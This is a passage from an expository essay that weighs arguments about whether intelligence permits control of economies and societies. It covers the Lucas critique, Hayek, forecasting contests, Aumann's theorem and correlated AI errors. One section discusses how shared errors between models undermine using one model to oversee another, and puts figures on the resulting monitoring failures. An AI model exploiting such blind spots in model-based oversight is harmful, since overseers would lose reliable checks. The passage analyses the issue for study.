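where $e$ stands for what people expect the controller to do. While the controller behaves as it always has, $e$ hardly changes, and the economy looks like a system of the same kind as the weather. When the controller adopts a new policy, $e$ changes and the old experience misleads. This is the fourth premise of the argument against control.

### How a policy can destroy the regularity it relies on

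In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas objected to the way governments used the forecasting models of his time to compare policies. Economists had estimated the models' numbers from years when other policies were in force. Lucas argued that people would adapt to a new policy, which would change those numbers.

Suppose that unemployment in some country, in per cent, follows the rule

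$$U=6-\tfrac12(\pi-\pi^e)$$

where $\pi$ is inflation and $\pi^e$ is the inflation people expected. (When prices rise faster than firms expected, they mistake the rise for extra demand for their own goods and hire more workers.) For thirty years inflation wobbles around 2 per cent and everybody expects 2 per cent. An economist who plots the figures finds a perfect fit with $U=7-\tfrac12\pi$. On that line, inflation of 6 per cent would bring unemployment down to 4 per cent for good, so the government tries it. From then on, people expect each year's inflation to be the same as last year's.

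| Year | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the policy | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 | 10 | 2 | 10 |

The policy works for one year. In year 2 people expect the same inflation, and unemployment returns to 6 per cent. The government can lower it again with inflation of 10 per cent, but when it brings inflation back to 2 per cent, unemployment jumps to 10 per cent. The economist's 7 was 6 plus half of expected inflation, so it changed when the policy changed what people expected. Something similar happened in the United States in the 1970s. In 1975 inflation was about 9 per cent and unemployment was 8.5 per cent, though higher oil prices were partly to blame.

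Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, noticed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. This is now called Goodhart's law, and it applies to changes in behaviour as well as in expectations. If a ministry pays schools by their exam results, teachers may drill pupils on past papers, and results improve even though the pupils know no more about the subject.

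Neither principle makes an economy uncontrollable. A government that knew the full rule, including $\pi^e$, could have predicted every row of the table and would have known which variable it could hold steady. It could keep inflation at 2 per cent indefinitely, but it could keep unemployment at 4 per cent only by raising inflation four points every year, and even that would stop working once people came to expect the rise.

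Expectations can also help the controller. New Zealand adopted a public inflation target in 1990 and many other countries followed, because firms that expect 2 per cent inflation set their prices to match. Such expectations do not hold inflation down by themselves, and US inflation reached about 9 per cent in 2022 despite a 2 per cent target.

A public forecast can be accurate even when people react to it, as Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed in 1954. Suppose 60 per cent of voters would choose a candidate if nobody published a forecast, and the candidate loses a quarter of a point of support for each point by which a published forecast exceeds 50. A forecast of 60 would then produce a vote of 57.5 and be wrong, but a forecast of 58 would produce a vote of 58. As long as the vote changes smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast will match the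 vote it produces. To find it, the forecaster must know how voters react, and a more intelligent forecaster might know this better.

### Hayek's argument from dispersed knowledge

Economists have argued for a century about whether a planner could run a whole economy. Ludwig von Mises began the dispute in 1920 by arguing that socialist planners could not calculate rationally. If the state owns every mine and factory, nobody buys or sells machines, so machines have no prices. Without prices, a planner choosing between a steel pipeline and an aluminium one can't tell which uses up resources that people need more elsewhere.

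Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the facts that matter to an economy are scattered among millions of people, and that many of them are local and short-lived. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling the half-empty holds of cargo ships. The shipper knows which ship has room this week, but it would sail before a ministry could compile the figures. Prices let other people act on such facts without learning them. For example, a buyer can respond to a rise in the price of tin without knowing what caused it.

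Some of this knowledge is tacit: people can use it but can't put it into words. A mechanic may hear that an engine is about to fail without being able to explain how he knows. In a later lecture, *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (1968), Hayek added that trading creates some of the knowledge. Nobody knows how many people will buy a new drink at two euros until somebody offers it at that price, so a planner has no figure to collect beforehand.

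A capable AI with enough sensors and records could gather much of the scattered knowledge, and machine learning can already extract some tacit knowledge from examples, such as recordings of failing engines. The knowledge that trading creates is harder to replace. A planner could offer the drink at different prices in different towns and watch what people bought, but doing this for every product would mean rebuilding most of a market.

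### Planning by trial and error, and by computer

The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered Mises in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936–37), which also bears on Hayek's later argument. In Lange's scheme, people choose their jobs and purchases freely, while a planning board sets the prices of machines and materials. Factory managers take those prices as given, pick the cheapest method, and expand production until one more unit costs as much as it sells for. The board raises the price of any good that runs short and lowers the price of any good that piles up.

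A planning board that raises the price of a good when there is a shortage and lowers it when there is a surplus is using feedback control. Suppose that at a price $p$ users want $120-10p$ tonnes of steel and mills make $20+10p$. The board starts at a price of 3 and finds a shortage of 40 tonnes. If it raises the price by 1 for every 40 tonnes of shortage, the price moves to 4, then 4.5, then 4.75, and settles towards 5, where users want the 70 tonnes that the mills make. The board can do this without knowing either formula. If it instead changed the price by 1 for every 10 tonnes of shortage or surplus, the price would alternate between 3 and 7 for ever. With several goods, even small adjustments can fail to settle, because the price of one good affects the demand for others. In 1960 Herbert Scarf constructed economies with three goods in which prices adjusted this way circle the levels that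 would balance supply and demand but never reach them. Hayek objected to Lange's proposal for such a board that it would revise prices far more slowly than traders do, and that many capital goods, such as machines built to order, have no standard price for it to set.

By the 1960s Lange thought computers had settled the matter. *The Computer and the Market* (1967) describes the market as an old-fashioned calculating device and proposes solving the economy's equations electronically in less than a second. Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell made a more detailed proposal in *Towards a New Socialism* (1993). They point out that each product directly uses only a small fraction of the others, so a computer can reach a good plan by successive approximations.

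Cosma Shalizi, whose later work with Henry Farrell treats markets as a way for limited minds to manage complexity, estimated the cost of an exact plan in a 2012 essay, *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*. Soviet planners dealt with some 12 million kinds of goods. Shalizi generously supposed that a computer could find the best plan for 12 million variables in one second, using a method whose running time grows as the 3.5th power of the number of variables. A real plan must also say where and when each good is available, which might multiply the variables by a thousand. The time then grows by a factor of

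$$1000^{3.5}\approx3.2\times10^{10}$$

and one second becomes a thousand years. But by 2019 theorists had found a method whose time grows roughly as the power 2.37. On Shalizi's other assumptions, that would cut the thousand years to about five months, and an approximate plan would take less. Of all the objections to planning, the cost of computing looks the most vulnerable to greater intelligence.

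The objection about incentives is harder to answer. A factory manager who expects that revealing spare capacity will raise next year's target has a reason to hide it, and Soviet managers often did. The computer then bases its plan on false figures for what the factories can produce.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this problem arises even in a single sale. Suppose a machine is worth between nothing and a million euros to its owner, and the same to a possible buyer, with every amount equally likely and each person knowing only their own figure. They should trade whenever the buyer values the machine more, but each can gain by misstating their figure. If trading is voluntary and no outsider subsidises it, no set of rules leads them to trade in all those cases. Under the best possible rules, they trade only when the buyer's figure is at least 250,000 euros higher, which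 loses about 16 per cent of the possible gains from trade. More computing power would not improve this result, and the limit applies to markets as well as planners. A superintelligent planner could get around it by using force, or by working out from other evidence what the machine is worth to each person.

### Predicting individual lives

In 2017, sociologists ran the Fragile Families Challenge to measure how well anyone could predict what happens in people's lives. It used a study that had followed more than 4,200 American families since the birth of a child around 1999. Contestants used data collected up to the child's ninth year to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's school grades, whether the household had suffered material hardship, and whether the child's main carer had been laid off. They trained their models on families whose outcomes they knew, and the organisers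 scored the models' predictions for other families.

The score was

$$R^2=1-\frac{\text{squared errors of the model}}{\text{squared errors of always predicting the average}}$$

so 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than the average. (The share of correct answers would have been less informative. Eviction affected about 6 per cent of the families, according to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, so anyone who always predicted "no eviction" would have been right about 94 per cent of the time.) As *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports, the best of 160 entries scored 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for layoffs. A score of 0.19 makes the typical error only 10 per cent smaller than that of somebody who predicts average grades for every child.

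The organisers might have chosen six unusually difficult outcomes. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, using the same study to predict 484 outcomes, from honours courses to how dark the home was. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome, drawing on more than 15,000 pieces of information. Some outcomes were much more predictable than others, but most were not very predictable. Even for the most predictable, the elaborate procedure was typically little better than a very simple one. However, the data covered only 2,121 families, and with so few cases a model can easily fit coincidences that don't hold for other families.

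*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023, using information up to 2020. In the first stage, 147 researchers used a survey of 1,382 people. A smaller group then used government registers covering about 6 million people.

The best register model identified 64 per cent of the people who had a child, and 55 per cent of the people it picked had one. The best survey model identified 66 per cent, and 91 per cent of its picks were right. The F1 score, $2rs/(r+s)$, combines the two percentages $r$ and $s$, and was 0.59 for the registers and 0.76 for the survey. A large language model and a network trained on life histories both scored 0.57 on the register data, slightly below the score of a standard method that uses decision trees. Adding people to the register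 data beyond about 100,000 hardly helped.

The survey sample contained a larger share of new parents, which inflates its score, but the register model still made larger errors when Sivak and colleagues compared the two models on the same people. Much of the survey's advantage came from asking people whether they intended to have children, which the registers don't record. A forecast based only on answers to that question scored 0.64, and the best survey models did much worse without it. Hayek's argument fits this case well, because people knew something about their own plans that 25 years of official records did not reveal.

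Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the remaining error was luck. They simulated people who differed only in age, partnership and intentions, and left conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure to chance. Even a perfect forecaster of these simulated people would score only 0.86 to 0.94 on the survey task. The best models scored well below that, so better data or methods may still help, though the simulation omits other kinds of chance, such as meeting a new partner. For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 families in depth, and they suggest that the sources of unpredictability they found may apply widely.

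A government rarely needs to know which couples will have a baby. If 6 million people each had an independent 15 per cent chance of having a child, 900,000 of them would have one, give or take about 900, or 0.1 per cent. Real births are not independent, because a recession or a new child benefit affects many couples at once. Uncertainty about the total therefore comes mainly from shared causes. One of these is the government's own policy, to which the Lucas critique applies.

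### AI forecasters and human experts

AI has improved much faster at forecasting public events. Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI programs and ten professional forecasters give probabilities for the same questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in the next quarter. The programs cannot see the professionals' forecasts. In spring 2026, 173 programs took part, and the two sides had 99 questions in common. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores of a team of leading programs against the professionals. A score of zero means that the two sides did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better.

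| Tournament | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gaps in 2026 are too small to distinguish from chance. Nine of the ten professionals each beat every program in the spring, but only four did in the summer.

Other comparisons have had similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) found several AI systems statistically tied with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate. In August 2026, AI programs held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* by de Neufville (2026),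 who works with a company that makes one of the programs. In November, Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI now equals or beats the best people on ordinary forecasting questions.

Part of this skill may consist of reading market prices. On ForecastBench, forecasters receive the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on events. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked 527 forecasters and found that 442 scored worse than the price and none reliably beat it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a financial interest in the result. The median superforecaster did not reliably beat the price either. A market price combines what many traders know. An AI that relies on the price is using the dispersed knowledge Hayek described,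 and would lose that source if it replaced the market.

A controller also has to predict what would happen if it acted, which is a different kind of forecast from the ones in these tournaments. Alexander reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI significantly worse at conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Experts there thought in November 2026 that AI was still behind the best superforecasters.

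Even a correct answer to a conditional question may mislead a controller. If a central bank raises interest rates next month, inflation this year will probably be high, because central banks raise rates when they expect inflation. That doesn't mean raising rates causes inflation. The institute is testing whether AI can tell correlations like this from causal effects in Freeciv, a strategy game where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

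### Landgrebe and Smith on non-ergodic systems

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that machines can never be generally intelligent. Their paper *Why machines will still not rule the world* (October 2026) defends this argument against recent objections. The argument has four premises.

1. Human beings and the environments in which they act are complex systems.
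2. Complex systems are non-ergodic, so their past is an unreliable guide to their future.
3. Mathematics can therefore never capture the whole behaviour of a complex system.
4. A computer can reproduce only behaviour that some mathematical model captures.

The conclusion is that no machine will ever have general intelligence. Turning this into an argument against control needs a further premise, that controlling a system requires an adequate model of all of it.

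A process is ergodic if the average over a long time for one member equals the average over all members at one moment. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the opposite with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round a fair coin multiplies a player's whole wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average factor is

$$\tfrac12(1.5)+\tfrac12(0.6)=1.05$$

so the average wealth of a large crowd of players grows by 5 per cent a round. But one player who goes on playing wins about half the time, and the growth factor per round approaches

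$$\sqrt{1.5\times0.6}=\sqrt{0.9}\approx0.949$$

which is a loss of about 5 per cent a round. Take four players who start with 100 euros and get the four possible results of two tosses. They end with 225, 90, 90 and 36 euros. The average has risen to 110.25, yet three of the four have lost money. After 100 rounds the expected wealth is about 13,000 euros, while the typical player has 52 cents and only about one player in seven is ahead.

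The gamble is non-ergodic, but it can be controlled, and intelligence helps. Three lines of arithmetic describe it completely, and a player who understands the gamble can do well by staking only a quarter of their wealth each round. The factors then become 1.125 and 0.9, and the long-run growth factor becomes $\sqrt{1.0125}\approx1.006$, so the typical player has about 186 euros after 100 rounds.

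Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that such a simple example does not generalise to real complex systems. Their argument about machine learning depends on a further claim, that a program trained on past data is not guaranteed to work when future data come from a different distribution. That is true, but a change in distribution is not the same as non-ergodicity. In the gamble, wealth is non-ergodic but the odds never change, so a program that learned the odds from the first thousand rounds could bet sensibly in the next thousand. The inflation example was different because people's expectations changed. Even then, the lack of a guarantee doesn't mean that a program will fail, since it can keep learning as the data change.

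The premise about models is weakest when applied to control, because control usually has a limited purpose, and Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models of complex systems work for limited purposes. The automated car in Arizona smoothed the flow of traffic on a ring without a model of the other drivers' minds. Xu and colleagues report that engineers have made blackouts rarer by giving the most connected substations backup power and by monitoring loads as they change. Neither measure requires knowing which line will fail next. Landgrebe and Smith also write that human brains respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation. If so, acting well in a complex system does not require a complete mathematical model of it, and Landgrebe and Smith need another reason why a machine could not do the same.

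Landgrebe and Smith's opponents often argue that a computer can simulate the brain because the brain is a physical system and a computer can simulate any physical system. Landgrebe and Smith reply that such a simulation would need the equations and starting state of some $10^{26}$ particles, which nobody can obtain. That is a good objection to copying a brain particle by particle, but it does not apply to programs that reach the same goals in another way, as Stockfish does at chess.

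Landgrebe and Smith distrust AI test results because developers train models on the tests, a case of Goodhart's law. They note that OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. They acknowledge that a bad test doesn't prove a lack of ability, but they predict that machines will fail on material that is continually renewed and absent from their training.

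Forecasting tournaments test AI programs on new material, since the answers don't exist when the programs make their forecasts, and the programs now do about as well as professionals. Unsolved mathematics problems are also new material. According to Alexander, top forecasters said in the summer of 2026 that AI had only a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. These are seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize, and AI has since solved one. Landgrebe and Smith might answer that mathematics is a "logic system", their term for a system that explicit equations capture, but they can't say that about elections and wars. Success at forecasting and mathematics is strong evidence against the claim that machines cannot cope with anything new, though it doesn't prove that they can do everything people can.

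### Whether intelligent parts make a system more complex

An economy might become harder to control if the people in it became more intelligent or had AI advisers. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator*, state that a system's complexity rises with the intelligence of its agents. Their example is a land battle, which may have few participants but is unpredictable because each is intelligent. They also write that completely rational players might remove the complexity, because standard game theory could then predict their actions. On this view, complexity would first rise with intelligence and later fall. They offer no measurements, but a simple model from economics shows the same pattern.

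Farmers decide in spring how much to plant. Suppose they all expect last year's price to repeat, and that price was one euro above normal. They plant too much, and the harvest pushes the price 1.20 euros below normal. The next year they plant too little, and the price rises to 1.44 euros above normal. If they all forecast the price correctly, the swings would stop, because the normal price is the only forecast that comes true when they all act on it.

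William Brock and Cars Hommes studied the cases in between in *A Rational Route to Randomness* (1997). In their model, farmers choose each year between relying on last year's price, which is free, and buying an accurate forecast, and they favour whichever has earned more. When the price is close to normal, last year's price is almost as good a guide, so farmers stop buying the forecast and the price swings grow. Once the swings are large, the forecast is worth buying again, and the price returns to near normal. Brock and Hommes showed that prices can become chaotic if farmers switch readily enough. Farmers who respond faster to evidence therefore make the market less predictable, unless they all have perfect foresight, which real people and AI systems will never have.

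A market's rules can matter more than its traders' intelligence. In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder filled a simulated auction with programs that bid at random but never at a loss. The programs captured nearly all the possible gains from trade, about as much as human traders did. Xue and colleagues' claim is too general, because the effect of intelligence on a system depends on what the system's members can do and what they compete for.

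Control also depends on how much more intelligent the controller is than the parts. A superintelligent tax authority would probably anticipate most attempts by today's firms to avoid a new tax. But if the firms had equally capable advisers, they might find gaps in the law as quickly as the authority closed them.

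## Whether better reasoners come to agree

The fifth premise of the argument against control holds that agents come into conflict as they grow more intelligent. Diverging beliefs could cause such conflict. But the best-known theorem on the subject implies that ideal reasoners who start from the same assumptions cannot knowingly disagree.

### Aumann's theorem

The economist Robert Aumann proved the agreement theorem in 1976. It concerns Bayesian agents, who give every claim a probability and revise it by the rules of probability when they learn something. As *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) states the theorem, the agents must share a correct prior, meaning the probabilities they held before either learned anything, and must have common knowledge of each other's current estimates. Common knowledge is a demanding condition. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains it with a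 forecast of rain. Alice's estimate $p$ is common knowledge if Bob thinks that it is $p$, Alice thinks that Bob thinks so, and so on without end. If Bob's estimate $q$ is common knowledge too, then $p=q$.

For example, someone draws a card at random from nine cards numbered 1 to 9, and Alice and Bob estimate the probability that it is a 3 or a 4. Alice learns only which of the groups 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9 contains the card. Bob learns only which of the groups 1–4, 5–8 and 9 contains it. Both know these rules, and the card is a 1.

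1. Alice knows that the card is a 1, 2 or 3, so she says "one third".
2. Bob knows that it is a 1, 2, 3 or 4, so he says "one half".
3. Bob's answer tells Alice that the card is no higher than 4. She already knew that, so she says "one third" again.
4. Bob reasons that if the card were a 4, Alice would now be certain of it. He rules out the 4 and says "one third".

After the second step, Alice and Bob have each heard the other's figure but still disagree, because Bob cannot tell how Alice interpreted his answer. Alice then changes his mind by repeating her figure.

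The proof assumes that both estimates are common knowledge. Then there is a set $M$ of possible cards that both know to contain the real one, and within $M$ Alice would give the estimate $p$ whatever her private information was. The probability of the event given $M$ is an average of those estimates, so it is also $p$. The same reasoning about Bob makes it $q$, so $p$ and $q$ must be equal.

Agreement doesn't guarantee that the agents have learned much. Suppose Alice sees one fair coin land, Bob sees another, and they estimate the probability that the two coins match. Both will say "one half" however many times they exchange estimates, although they would know the answer if they told each other what they had seen.

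### How much talking agreement takes

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) that two agents with a common prior can agree within $\varepsilon$ with high probability by exchanging on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ bits. Agreement within 0.1 takes on the order of 100 bits, and agreement within 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000, regardless of how much the agents know. This makes the theorem more relevant in practice, since real agents can't exchange everything they know.

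A simpler version of the argument, in which the agents take turns to announce their exact estimates, shows why. Whoever speaks next has heard the other's last figure, so on average the new figure is at least as accurate. If the two figures differ by more than $\varepsilon$ in a share $\delta$ of cases, the average squared error falls by at least $\varepsilon^2\delta$ with that message. The error starts no higher than 1 and can't go below 0, so this can happen at most

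$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\delta}$$

times. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.1, that is 1,000 messages. Aaronson's result also weakens an obvious objection to Aumann, that real people never have perfect common knowledge, because near-agreement doesn't require it.

The common prior is harder to defend. Suppose Alice starts out thinking that a minister is as likely to be corrupt as not, while Bob puts the chance at 1 per cent. They then hear a witness make an accusation that is nine times as likely if the minister is corrupt as if the minister is honest. Alice's estimate rises to 90 per cent and Bob's to about 8 per cent, and neither has made a mistake. Three such independent witnesses would bring them to 99.9 and 88 per cent, so enough evidence eventually brings their estimates together if both trust it equally. But if Bob thinks the witnesses belong to a smear campaign and accuse mainly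 honest ministers, each accusation moves him further from Alice. More intelligence would help Bob check whether the campaign exists, but better arithmetic alone would not bring their estimates closer.

### Numerate people and political data

In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) tested whether skill with numbers leads people to agree when they look at the same data. They gave 1,111 American adults a short numeracy test and then a table of results to interpret. One version of the table was about a skin cream.

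| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

In the table, the rash improved in 75 per cent of the patients who used the cream and 84 per cent of those who did not, so the cream did harm. Someone who looked only at the largest number might conclude that it works. A second version swapped the column headings, which made the cream effective. Two more versions used the same numbers for cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns, with crime going down or up instead of the rash getting better or worse.

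When the data were about a skin cream, more numerate people were more likely to answer correctly, whatever their politics. When the data were about a handgun ban, numeracy helped mainly if the correct answer suited the participant's side. People were more likely to read these data correctly when they supported their politics, by about 25 percentage points among the less numerate and about 45 among the more numerate. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people use their skill selectively, checking the arithmetic only when their first impression is unwelcome.

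That is evidence against the idea that better reasoning always reduces disagreement, but it doesn't prove a political motive. A person with good reasons to think that such bans reduce crime will naturally look for a mistake when a table seems to show the opposite, so different priors could explain some of the gap. The test also measures numeracy, which is much narrower than intelligence. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues point out in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* that this research has been done mainly in the United States and on gun control.

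Attempts to repeat the finding have had mixed results. Cristina Ballarini and Steven Sloman failed to reproduce it in 2017, but Kahan and Ellen Peters replied that year with a larger study that reproduced it. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample chosen to represent the US population. It is therefore doubtful that political data divide numerate people more than others. If the 2023 result is right, numeracy doesn't make partisans less biased either.

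### Whether capable AI models make the same mistakes

On questions with one right answer, highly accurate reasoners must agree most of the time. Two AI models that are each right 90 per cent of the time must give the same answer at least 80 per cent of the time, and two perfect models would always agree. It is an open question whether models also agree when they are both wrong.

To measure this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared how often two models agree, $c_{\text{obs}}$, with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree, $c_{\text{exp}}$:

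$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The measure counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for how confident each model is. The team sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy on two large sets of multiple-choice questions, then compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped.

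Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend with a simpler measure, how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

| Kim and colleagues' data | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

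Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more, but accurate models also shared more errors when they came from different companies and had different basic designs. A third test, in which 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions, gave a similar result.

These comparisons may exaggerate the similarity, because some questions are harder for everybody. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard. Two models each get 95 per cent of the easy questions and 25 per cent of the hard ones right, and their errors are independent within each half. Each model is right 60 per cent of the time overall, so a formula based only on their accuracy would predict that both are right or both wrong on $0.6^2+0.4^2=52$ per cent of the questions. The real figure would be 76.5 per cent, even though the models share no quirks.

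When Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) accounted for question difficulty in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But difficulty has to be estimated from the models' own answers, so if all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects just look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models on their own, for example, the models seemed unrelated to one another. For HELM, they could not determine whether the excess agreement came from difficulty or from shared blind spots. The more varied models on the Hugging Face leaderboard still clustered by developer, so some of the similarity there is real. The analysis measured how much excess agreement exists but did not test whether it grows with capability.

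Newer results also conflict. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 typically reported for human forecasters. The human figures come from other questions, so the comparison is inexact. Some correlation is also unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) tested ten models on 62 tasks and found a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of the two best, a Claude and a Gemini model. The test was small, but its result contradicts the idea that the best models are always the most alike.

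Shared errors reduce the value of asking one model to check another. If each of two models accepts a share $p$ of false claims, and their errors have a correlation $\rho$, both accept

$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

of them. With $p=0.2$, independent models would both be fooled by 4 per cent of false claims. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied 15 models whose weights anyone can download, reading the models' judgements from their internal activity. They found correlations of 0.36 within a family of models and 0.26 between families. At those levels the joint failures in this example come to about 10 and 8 per cent. The second model still catches more than half of the first one's errors, but choosing it from another family adds little.

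Models can all fail together more often than the overlap in errors between pairs of them suggests. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 67 frontier models all failed 17 of 330 open-ended mathematics problems, more than twice as many as the pairwise overlaps predicted. The effect did not appear on a set of multiple-choice questions. Tieman and Markou (2026) offer a partial remedy in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They compressed pairs of models' answers to unrelated prompts to measure how much structure the texts shared, then chose teams of five whose answers had the least in common. By majority vote, these teams gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other equally capable teams.

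The cause of the similarity is uncertain. Developers train their models on much of the same text, and some train them on other models' output, so the similarity may come from shared training more than from intelligence. In Aumann's terms, the models may share a prior. Minds that developed separately might agree less. Even so, none of these results shows models' beliefs diverging as the models improve, which the fifth premise would require.

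### Whether open-ended answers converge

Many requests have no right answer, so accuracy can't force agreement on them. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each. They turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 for identical answers. When one model answered the same question repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most answered that time is a river.

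Jiang and colleagues used randomly paired answers as a reference, and these had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. But answers to different questions naturally have little in common. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that a fairer comparison is between two answers to the same question that express different ideas, such as one that describes time as a river and one that describes it as a thief. Such pairs score about 0.7, and 20 to 32 per cent of them exceed 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after the correction.

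The critique also rejects the claim that the metaphors form two groups, rivers and weavers, because the answers were more concentrated than that. In the answers that Jiang's team shared with the critics, the river appeared in 90 per cent and weaving in only 3 per cent. The river also appeared in 81 per cent of answers from 15 mostly newer models. Nobody has collected matching answers from people, who have compared time to a river since antiquity. The studies also don't test whether more capable models are more alike. Users can reduce some of the sameness by changing the prompt. When the critics told the models to write as a poet known for startling images, the answers became measurably more varied, though the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise.

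### Agreeing on the facts and wanting different things

Imagine two perfect forecasters who advise on how much water to release from a reservoir. They agree on every consequence.

| Water released | Wheat harvest (tonnes) | Salmon returning |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Half | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| Most | 4,000 | 9,000 |

One of them wants as much wheat as possible and recommends releasing a little. The other wants as many salmon as possible and recommends releasing most of it. Neither has overlooked anything, so neither can change the other's mind by pointing to a fact. In decision theory, an agent picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

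$$\sum_o P(o\mid a)\,U(o)$$

where $P(o\mid a)$ is the probability that the action leads to outcome $o$ and $U(o)$ is how much the agent wants that outcome. Aumann's theorem concerns $P$ and places no condition on $U$.

Better forecasts settle disputes about means. A farmer who opposes a water release only because she expects it to flood her fields will drop the objection if she learns that it won't. Much political disagreement is probably about both means and ends, so greater intelligence could reduce it considerably without ending it.

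Some philosophers believe there are moral facts that a good enough reasoner would discover. Reasoners' goals might then converge as their beliefs do, but only if they also came to care about those facts. According to Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, this need not happen, because almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. The thesis is only about what is possible, so the goals of real agents could still turn out to be similar.

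Different goals can also prevent agreement on the facts. Aumann's theorem and Aaronson's bound both assume that agents report honestly, but agents with different goals may have reason to mislead each other. Suppose the forecasters are imperfect and only the one who wants wheat has measured the soil. She gains by exaggerating how much of the harvest a large release of water would destroy, and her colleague, who knows this, has reason to discount what she says. They may therefore keep disagreeing about the harvest, however well each of them reasons.

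## Why agents who reason alike overload a shared resource

Agents can also fail to coordinate when they agree on the facts and want the same thing. This happens in congestion games, where the value of using a resource, such as a road, charging point or wireless channel, depends on how many others use it. Two papers from 2026 report that more capable or more sophisticated AI agents can overload a shared resource more often, which would support the premise that greater intelligence leads to failed coordination.

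### The El Farol bar

*Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) introduced the best-known congestion game, which is based on El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Each week 100 people decide whether to go, and the evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 come. They cannot consult one another, and they know only how many people came in past weeks.

Any attendance forecast that everyone shares will be wrong. If all 100 people expect a quiet night, they all go, and if they all expect a crowd, nobody goes. The vote in an election can change smoothly with a published forecast, but attendance at the bar jumps from 100 to 0 as the shared forecast passes 60, so no shared forecast can match the attendance it produces. A better forecasting method therefore helps one person only while most of the others don't have it.

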